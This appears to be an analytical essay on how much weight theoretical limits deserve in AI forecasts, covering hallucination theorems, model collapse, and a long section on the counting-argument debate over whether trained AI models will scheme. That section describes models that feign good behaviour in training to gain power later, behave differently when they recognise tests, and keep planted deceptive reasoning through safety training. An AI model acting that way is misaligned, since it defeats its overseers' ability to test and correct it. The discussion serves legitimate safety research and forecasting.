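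The proof constructs this "truth" from the models' own answers, so the truth need not resemble anything people ask about. The proof also doesn't show how often the errors occur. Suppose both lists run from short to long, and a model has 7 billion weights at two bits each, or 14 billion bits in total. The proof then guarantees errors only on questions roughly as long as the model, which is nearly two gigabytes of text. If the models were listed in a different order, the same model could come first and be wrong about everything, but only because the correct answers would then be defined to contradict it.

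Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that an infinite set of errors can have a tiny probability. Suppose half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question of more than 20 words makes infinitely many different errors, but it gets only about one question in a million wrong.

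Suzuki and colleagues also proved that, for any set of correct answers and any source of questions, enough correct training data can make the probability of error arbitrarily small. This result is consistent with the diagonal theorem, but neither is a forecast. Their proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer. If the alphabet has 27 symbols and only one question in 200 is longer than ten characters, their formula requires more than 10¹⁹ examples to guarantee an error rate below 1%. They acknowledge that this is a huge amount and say that realistic assumptions about language would reduce it.

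Xu and colleagues drew a much stronger practical conclusion. They wrote that without external aids such as databases or human control, language models "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making", and called this a direct corollary. It isn't one, because whether a system is safe enough depends on how often it fails and what the failures cost, and the theorem contains neither. They also say that the theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about the truth from outside its training examples, for instance from a search engine. (The paper also lists tasks that need more computing steps than a model takes, an argument much like that of *Hallucination Stations*.)

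### Why models guess

A model can avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Yet when they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

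"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes hallucination partly to tests. Of the ten widely used tests it covers, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the others, but if it guesses, it scores 64 on average and gives 36 false answers. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing.

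As a remedy, they propose that existing tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Someone who is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering. This establishes what the best strategy is under each scoring rule. How much of the guessing in real models comes from the tests is a separate question, which the paper does not measure.

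### Measured error rates in 2026

One test that penalises guessing is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which asks difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. In the results from around the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 would have ranked first on right answers alone, with 68%, but its net score was only 46 because it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and its published figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong.

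The company's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right. The lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, which therefore answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test a year earlier, the lowest rate was 28%, and the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. Gemini 3 Pro, which took the lead soon afterwards, had a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The comparison between years is rough because the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

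Errors are less common in everyday use. Aigazine reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where about 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. Another AI model with web access graded the responses. But models still make surprising mistakes on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a best score of 92.4% on Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time.

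### Training on other models' output

The second argument concerns the data for future models. As the web fills with machine-written text, new models will learn partly from the output of old ones. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that this can cause "model collapse".

The researchers further trained a small language model, with 125 million weights, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. That model generated an artificial version of the collection, which they used to train the next model, and they repeated the process over several generations. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of about 34, and training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture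 with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the real articles in every generation's training data, the damage was minor.

When each model trains on text written by the previous one, rare cases disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain bird, and each model trains on 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, later models have no sentences about the bird to learn from.

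The same thing happens to a bell curve when each generation fits a new curve to samples from the last. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a proof that the variance shrinks to zero, leaving a single point. With 100 samples per generation and the simplest estimate of variance, the variance falls by an average of 1% per generation, so about 37% remains after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

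These calculations assume that every generation throws away all the earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the real data and adding each new batch of synthetic data to it. For linear regression, they could calculate both results. If each batch replaces the last, test error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as high after ten. If the batches accumulate, the tenth makes up only a tenth of the data, and its noise adds only a hundredth as much error as the first. The total never exceeds

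1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of a model trained on the original data alone.

Other researchers dispute how well accumulating data protects against collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and that fresh real data may be necessary in every generation. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulating synthetic data gives worse results than training on real data alone. That finding is compatible with the linear regression calculation, in which the error can be up to 64% higher than with real data but doesn't grow without limit.

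Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four phenomena under that name, including errors that grow without limit and outputs that become alike. In a 2025 position paper, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions, some of them in conflict. They concluded that several of the best-known collapse scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions and are easy to avoid. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a review from August 2026, calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, which developers have no reason to do. It adds that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, but whether that is true depends heavily on the definition.

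Developers deliberately train models on synthetic data, partly because human-written text is running short. About 40% of the training text for Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, was synthetic. Much of it came from GPT-4o, but Phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. To train its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek had an earlier version generate solutions to problems, discarded the wrong ones, and kept about 600,000 samples.

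The simple models of collapse leave out this selection. If a model solves 60% of a set of problems and a reliable checker discards the failures, the next model trains only on correct solutions, so the checker adds information the first model lacked. Selection works best in mathematics and programming, where solutions are easy to check. It doesn't protect variety, because a checker that accepts every correct solution does nothing to stop unusual methods from disappearing.

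### Errors that never reach zero, and systems too unreliable to use

The five checks drawn from the 1990s give different results for these arguments. Kalai and Vempala's theorem does well on all five if the forecast is about base models and arbitrary facts. It is a lower bound, its typical case is realistic, and Kalai and Vempala named the further training that could get around it. A forecast about finished products fails the third and fourth checks, because products can decline to answer or look things up. It also has to account for the low error rates of some current models.

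Xu and colleagues' theorem treats the worst case as typical and counts distinct errors rather than how often they occur. The forecast that AI will decline as synthetic text spreads assumes that developers discard real data and keep bad output. Anyone who makes this forecast must also explain why models trained on large amounts of synthetic data have continued to improve. A model trained on unfiltered web text could still lose rare knowledge, and average test scores might not reveal the loss.

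These theorems support the modest claim that errors will not reach zero, at least for a base model asked about arbitrary facts. The forecast that language models will stay too unreliable to use needs more evidence, including how often a system errs on the task, how much harm each error does and how easily somebody can catch it. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, answering is worthwhile on average when right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than c to one. On the Artificial Analysis questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers is about 13 to 1 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 3 to 1 for Claude Fable 5.1. Both models could be good enough to suggest where a lawyer should look first, but not to set drug doses without a check.

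## 2023 to 2026: the overfitting record in the dispute over scheming

Critics have used the history of overfitting to argue against the forecast that a future AI model may scheme. A scheming model behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later, much as an embezzler might work hard for years to get access to a company's accounts.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "scheming" only for models that perform well in training so that they, or other AIs, can gain power later. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, is somewhat better than humans, and has gone through standard training on long and varied real-world tasks. He thought shorter tasks could lower the risk and greater abilities would raise it. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes nearly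 the same behaviour under another name.

### Counting goals

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model will do well in training if it wants gold coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with gold coins. These are all fairly specific goals. But a model that wants as many paperclips as possible over all of time could also do well, if it expects that collecting coins now will stop its developers from changing its goal. So could a model that wants staples, or happiness, or almost anything else in the long run. Far more goals therefore lead to good performance through scheming than without it. According to the counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

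Carlsmith sets out this argument but doesn't accept it as it stands, because it seems to assume that training is equally likely to arrive at each of the goals. Even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may eat Mexican food because he likes it better. Similarly, people build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't a car.

He also gives an example with an invented ratio. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each training step can cut the range of possible goals in half. Then 100 steps are enough to offset the imbalance, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. Even an enormous ratio would matter little if training favoured non-schemers. He thinks it may, because a schemer has to spend some of its reasoning on its secret plan, which could hurt its performance.

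He does find some force in what he calls the "hazy" counting argument, though he describes it as "unprincipled and informal". In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody has a strong reason to think that training avoids it.

### The same count applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalises has to get new examples right, while one that overfits can do anything on them. Far more functions therefore overfit than generalise, so by the same reasoning, training should produce a network that overfits.

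Their example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. Among all the functions that fit the 992 training problems, every answer to a new problem is equally common, so a function picked at random would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 tries. Trained networks do generalise to new problems, so training doesn't pick at random from these functions.

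The pessimists of the 1990s mostly reasoned from capacity bounds and rules of thumb rather than this kind of count, but they made a similar mistake. They judged what training would find by what a network could represent.

Belrose and Pope use a picture from Huang, Emam and colleagues' *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) to answer the objection that networks which fit the data but generalise badly may simply be hard to reach. Ordinary training on a task of separating two classes of points in a spiral pattern reached near-perfect accuracy on the training points and 98.5% on new ones. Huang and colleagues then started from weights saved during training and searched for bad solutions by also rewarding the network for wrong answers on a second set of points. Near each saved network, they found one that fitted the training points almost perfectly but scored below 53% on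 new points, where guessing gives 50%. With photographs of house numbers, two networks of the same design both got every training image right, but one scored 97.1% on new images and the other 28.2%.

Bad solutions therefore exist all along the path that training takes. Huang and colleagues think training misses them because they occupy so little space. They found that small random changes to the weights did much more damage to a bad solution than to a good one, so the region of weights around it that still fits the data is narrower. In many dimensions, a small difference in width makes a huge difference in volume. For a network with 270,000 weights, a region that is 10% wider in every direction has more than 10¹¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume.

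They also built a task where this preference for boundaries with room around them, which usually suits people's purposes, leads to the wrong answer. The correct boundary was a circle that passed through a very narrow gap between two rings of points, but the network drew an irregular boundary that stayed away from most of the points.

The parody also implies that larger networks should overfit more. Belrose and Pope write that wider networks "never generalize worse" if developers adjust the training settings to suit the width. That claim may be too strong when data are scarce, because Kim and colleagues found that their largest language model did worse than a smaller one until they greatly increased the weight decay.

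### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. They write that the principle works for dice because people make dice to be fair. If it were applied to the angle at which a die comes to rest, it would predict that dice often end up balanced on a corner. It would also give every event a probability of 50% if the two possible outcomes were "it happens" and "it doesn't".

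*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to make the same point. A triangle with equal sides has its corners on a circle, and a random straight line is drawn across the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that the part of the line inside the circle is longer than a side of the triangle. The answer is 1/3 if the line is drawn through two random points on the circle, 1/2 if it is drawn through a random point on a radius, at right angles to that radius, and 1/4 if the midpoint of the part inside the circle is chosen at random. The puzzle has no answer until somebody says how the line is chosen, and according to the post, the same is true of an AI's goals.

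A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method of choosing goals, unless someone designs the method to favor them. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. Most possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would presumably produce no legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that produces harmless goals as reliably. The author still thinks counts provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers train AI systems.

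Someone could try to save the argument by applying indifference only to goals, as the deeper cause of behaviour. Belrose and Pope reply that an AI's goals are only a description of patterns in its behaviour, and that networks are unlikely to have a separate slot in which one goal can replace another. This is a weaker part of their case, because some people scheme even though people have no obvious slot for goals either.

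### Counting programs instead of functions

In the comments on the essay, Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He argued that a valid argument must count algorithms, not functions from inputs to outputs, and that counting algorithms predicts that networks generalise.

Suppose we choose a 1,000-bit program at random from those that reproduce a set of points on a line. If computing the line takes 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, like comments that the computer ignores, so there are 2⁹⁰⁰ such programs. If storing every point in a table takes 600 bits, 400 are left free, including any that determine the program's answers elsewhere, so there are only 2⁴⁰⁰ of these. Nearly all the programs that fit the data therefore compute the line, even though there are a vast number of ways to depart from it.

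This kind of count can still favour schemers. Steven Byrnes argued in a later comment on the essay that "The goal is" is a shorter instruction than "The goal is helpfulness". If random bits fill the space after "is", the goal will almost certainly not be helpfulness. The model can still do well in training, because a capable schemer gives the right answers whatever its goal. Byrnes conceded that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts against scheming. He also assumed a model already capable of long-term planning and effective deception.

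Hubinger's reply shows that the parody doesn't refute every possible counting argument, but it doesn't show that schemers are common among the networks that training could produce. Belrose doubted that reasoning about random programs applies to neural networks at all. Hubinger agreed that researchers don't understand the space of network weights well enough to do the count there, and wrote that he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely.

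### Was it reasonable to expect overfitting?

Carlsmith replied that a person who knew nothing about how training behaves would have been right to give overfitting a substantial probability. Suppose Bob's city has 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and he spends an afternoon playing golf. Someone who counted venues and guessed that he was at a cinema would have been wrong, but that mistake is little evidence of where he will eat dinner. To use the overfitting record as evidence against scheming, someone has to name a property that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but the two sides dispute whether schemers are simple.

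This is a good answer to the claim that one failed counting argument discredits all others. It is a weaker excuse for the pessimists of the 1990s, because they had evidence about training. By 2000, Lawrence, Caruana and their colleagues had published several cases of oversized networks that predicted well.

Another commenter argued that networks avoid overfitting today because people worked hard to prevent it, and that nobody has done the equivalent for scheming. The record only partly supports this. The 2012 ImageNet winner needed measures against overfitting, but the networks Neyshabur and colleagues trained improved as they got larger, even without such measures.

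The comment does point to an important difference between overfitting and scheming. Engineers could measure overfitting and then try something else. A schemer would behave well on any test it recognised as a test, so the same trial and error might not work.

### Experiments on which solutions training finds

Researchers can now partly measure what Hubinger said nobody could count. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how much of the space of weights behaves almost exactly like a given network. For a small language model with 31 million weights, they put the chance of hitting such a region by drawing weights at random at about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. Networks that overfitted occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised. Scherlis and Belrose take this to support the idea that a network's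 design gives simple functions more of the weight space, and that training tends to end up in larger regions. They think training probably doesn't sample exactly in proportion to volume. They also found that the simplest way of estimating volume, which Huang and colleagues had used, can give estimates that are too low by millions of orders of magnitude.

The experiment compared only networks that overfit with networks that generalise. A similar comparison between a schemer and an honest model that does equally well in training would bear directly on the dispute.

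Hubinger cited an experiment in which he and his colleagues had trained models to reason deceptively. Safety training then removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Critics answered that the researchers had planted the behaviour, and that scheming which arose by itself might respond differently to safety training. The result gives reason to doubt that training would automatically remove scheming, but it doesn't show that training would produce it.

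Other experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules to find solutions that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong ones. A model's internal activity before the extra training predicted how well it would behave afterwards on particular questions, which suggests that its earlier training matters a great deal.

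The effect can also depend on trivial details. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to cure misaligned models, but the quick cure came largely from a difference in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about why the misbehaviour spreads so widely. These models misbehave openly, so they aren't schemers. But they are difficult to reconcile with Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that "generalize the way humans want".

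### A schemer would have a low test error

A schemer behaves well whenever it appears to be in training, so it would do well on new examples from the same source as its training data. Large networks' success on such examples therefore rules out the parody's conclusion but not scheming. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that good performance often carries over to test sets that look quite different. Unlike a test set of unusual photographs, however, a chance to gain power might give a schemer a reason to behave differently.

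A much simpler system shows how a low test error can hide the wrong goal. A comment on the essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level. The program learned to go right rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference on levels of the same kind. Training had found a simple rule, as the overfitting record would suggest, but not the intended one. Varying the data slightly, by moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, was enough to fix the problem.

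Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody doesn't support so low a number. It removes one reason to expect scheming, by showing that the number of possible functions is the wrong quantity to use (the third of the five checks). Carlsmith says an argument of this general kind accounts for a decent portion of his own estimate, so he would have to lower it if the hazy version of the argument failed too. How far depends on evidence about what training favours.

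Belrose and Pope briefly give two reasons to think scheming is unlikely. The first is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour completely on subtle signs that it could succeed. The second is that scheming takes long chains of reasoning, which are hard to fit into a network that works like a collection of shallow ones. The second argument applies mainly to models that don't write out their reasoning. The first is more promising, but models already give very different answers to questions that differ by one word, so it is hard to see how it could justify a probability of scheming as low as one in a thousand.

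## How much weight a theoretical limit deserves in a forecast

Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of scheming is about 250 times as high as Belrose and Pope's, and nothing has happened yet that could show which is closer. Forecasts of test scores are easier to judge because the results come in on a known date.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported an actual score of 50.3%, which the forecasters had considered extremely unlikely. They also underestimated progress on MMLU's exam questions but overestimated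 it on a test that uses images altered to fool networks.

Luck made the MATH forecast look worse than it was. The record-breaking result came out on the day of the deadline, and the previous record was only about 7%, so a day earlier the forecasters would have been too optimistic. But they also underestimated later progress. They had predicted just over 50% for June 2025, and the forecasting site Metaculus settled Barnett's question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) at 94.8% in January 2025.

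The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting general questions) and 89 experts forecast risks to humanity, as Hadshar (2023) describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

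| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the medal question, the superforecasters' squared error was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. An event with a probability of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 times. Progress in language models was behind all four results, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

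FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI introduced in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. Epoch AI had written beside its sample problems that some might resist AI for decades. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, a small play-money market, put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year at 4% and thought 60% to 70% was the most likely range.

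Some of the rise came from fixes to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If all 19 had wrong official answers, a perfect solver would have scored 62% on the old version. The range traders favoured was therefore a sensible forecast for the test as it stood in May, although the market's rules allowed for a revised version.

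Longer forecasts have no outcomes yet. In April and May 2026 the institute asked a panel when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives a probability of roughly 40% by 2050.

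In the same panel's short-range forecast, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR announced a figure of 3.1 hours, already close to the forecast.

The panel had also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came in November 2026.

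### The reasons forecasters gave

These underestimates alone don't show that theory misled the forecasters. Showing that would require evidence of why they made their forecasts, and the reasons they published are mostly about trends and difficulty.

For *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI scored the forecasts of 421 people surveyed by the publication AI Digest and read the explanations some of them had written. The median forecast for the original FrontierMath problems was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters did worse on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Some thought the tasks looked hard, and many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that would draw attention to the danger.

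Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 by extending trends and adding up the likely gains from particular improvements, such as larger models. A year later the best MATH score was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range (Steinhardt 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*). He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. The tournament's superforecasters did worse at first. Their early forecasts gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024, because they had not accounted for the jump to 50% in the summer of 2022.

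None of these explanations cites a theorem. A better test would be to count the theorems cited in the 1.7 million words of forecasters' reasons that Murphy and colleagues have collected.

An informal argument for a limit, based on intuition about the training method rather than proof, misled at least one researcher. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) recalls being fairly certain in about 2021 that a model trained to predict the next token could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He also thought that such training would not lead a model to represent how the world works. He therefore expected language models to remain toys, and he now writes that he was wrong.

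### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Optimistic forecasts have been just as wrong. Carlini quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying in the 1970s that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but neither happened on time.

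Hinton had good reason to expect progress in reading scans, but a radiologist's job also includes talking to other doctors, performing procedures and taking responsibility for mistakes. Similarly, a car that drives well on most roads still has to handle the rare situations that cause accidents. In both cases the optimists forecast something different from what they had measured, which is the problem covered by the third of the five checks applied to good news.

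Other scored forecasts have a similar pattern. One analyst, writing on Open Philanthropy's website but not on its behalf, reviewed a set of AI forecasts and concluded that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated measures such as computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Economic forecasts can also be too low. The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion.

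In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence published ten AI forecasts, five with a probability of about 80% and five with about 20%. It scored them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI was well ahead of the forecasts in mathematics. It had solved the hardest problem of that year's Olympiad (80%) and had proved enough new results to meet, at least in spirit, the forecast of a publishable paper (20%). But nobody had found an AI that could organise a wedding for 100 guests (20%), and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party (80%). The post's author notes that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, and that they also make good forecasting questions because they are easy to specify.

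Outside AI, the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow changes.

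### Limits that held

People retell the story of the oversized networks because the pessimists were wrong. Limits that hold make duller stories, so a list of famous predictions about what machines can't do will overrepresent the ones that failed.

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy communication channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry messages reliably. If a channel flips 11% of bits at random, sending 1,000 bits reliably takes about 2,000 transmitted bits. Engineers have come very close to Shannon's limit but never passed it. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That limit has also held, and it applies to AI as much as to any other software.

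Some limits remain true, but people find methods they don't apply to. A program that sorts ten names by comparing two at a time needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, because ten names have 3,628,800 possible orders and 21 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2,097,152. A program that puts names into piles by their first letter doesn't compare names with one another, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

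Reported successes can also be a biased sample, because AI companies announce the open problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they tried without success. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) avoided this by giving five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra, which had a nearly perfect score on Tier 4, solved two of them (3%). Even two solutions to open problems are impressive, but the announcements alone would have suggested a much higher success rate.

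Forecasters also have good reason not to rely too heavily on the 1990s, a single episode in which slow computers and small datasets probably held neural networks back more than theory did. The pessimists were also right for a long time. A 1995 forecast that large networks would not dominate image recognition within fifteen years would have scored well, because their ImageNet victory didn't come until 2012. Forecasters who correctly judge what is eventually possible can still make bad forecasts for the next decade.

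Another weakness of the five checks is that they come from a case whose outcome everyone knew. A fair test would give judges many old arguments for theoretical limits, with the names and outcomes removed, and see whether the checks pick out the ones that held. Without such a test, the checks can find gaps in an argument, but nobody knows how often arguments with those gaps turn out to be right.

Progress can also stop for reasons that no theorem covers. Carlini gives the example of the American space programme, whose share of the federal budget rose fortyfold in the seven years after 1958 and then fell by half within five more. Someone extending the trend in 1965 might have predicted a base on the Moon, which was physically possible but never built because the money ran out.

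### Proved limits and expected limits

Experts often believe in limits that nobody has proved, and two results from 2026 show how such beliefs can fail in either direction.

The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster method in 1960, which Scientific American illustrates with 12 × 34. The school method needs four products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's needs only three: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting the first two from the third leaves 10, which is the number of tens, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. Using the trick repeatedly on long numbers cuts the work to about n^1.58 steps.

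In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that n log n steps would be enough to multiply two n-digit numbers, and Harvey and van der Hoeven eventually found a method that achieves this, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Nobody had proved that a faster method couldn't exist, but most experts thought this one was the best possible, and one article about it was titled *Multiplication hits the speed limit* (2019). In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes very slightly fewer steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in his post *The Mathocalypse*.

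Experts were too hopeful about matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations by the school method, and at least n² by any method, since the answer has n² entries. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. Opinions on this came down to "a sense of how the world should be", according to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021). In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes ten times as many operations as it would if the exponent were 2.

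Earlier proved limits on matrix multiplication applied only to particular methods. Theorists had shown that the technique behind the records of recent decades could not get the exponent below about 2.37, and that broad extensions of it could not get below about 2.31. Both theorems still hold, so the new method, which reaches 2.25, must work in a way they don't cover.

A forecaster should therefore give almost no chance to a general method for exact matrix multiplication that takes about n^2.1 arithmetic operations. Before October 2026, a faster way to multiply integers deserved a low probability, because many able people had failed to find one, but not one near zero. Most of the limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass also rest on unproved assumptions, such as TC0 ≠ NC1. These assumptions may well be true, but the confidence in them is the same kind that experts had that integer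 multiplication could not be done faster than n log n.

### From an argument to a probability

Suppose a forecaster thinks that an ability is as likely as not to arrive by some date, and then reads a limit argument against it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of such an argument if the ability arrives) / (chance of such an argument if it doesn't).

People publish limit arguments about almost every ability, including many that arrive soon afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of seeing such an argument is 0.6 if the ability is going to arrive and 0.8 if it isn't. Nobody has measured these chances. With these figures, seeing an argument lowers the odds that the ability will arrive from 1 to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the probability from 50% to 43%.

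A forecaster is much less likely to find an argument that survives every check if the ability is coming. If the chance of finding one is 0.05 in that case and 0.5 otherwise, the odds fall from 1 to 0.1, and the probability falls to 9%. The starting probability also matters. A forecaster who began at 90%, perhaps because of a steady trend, would drop to 87% after the weak argument and 47% after the strong one.

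Several weak arguments add up only if they are independent. Five independent arguments that each multiply the odds by 0.75 would lower a forecaster's probability from 50% to 19%. But if all five assume that a model has to answer in a single pass, they share one weakness and should count for little more than one argument.

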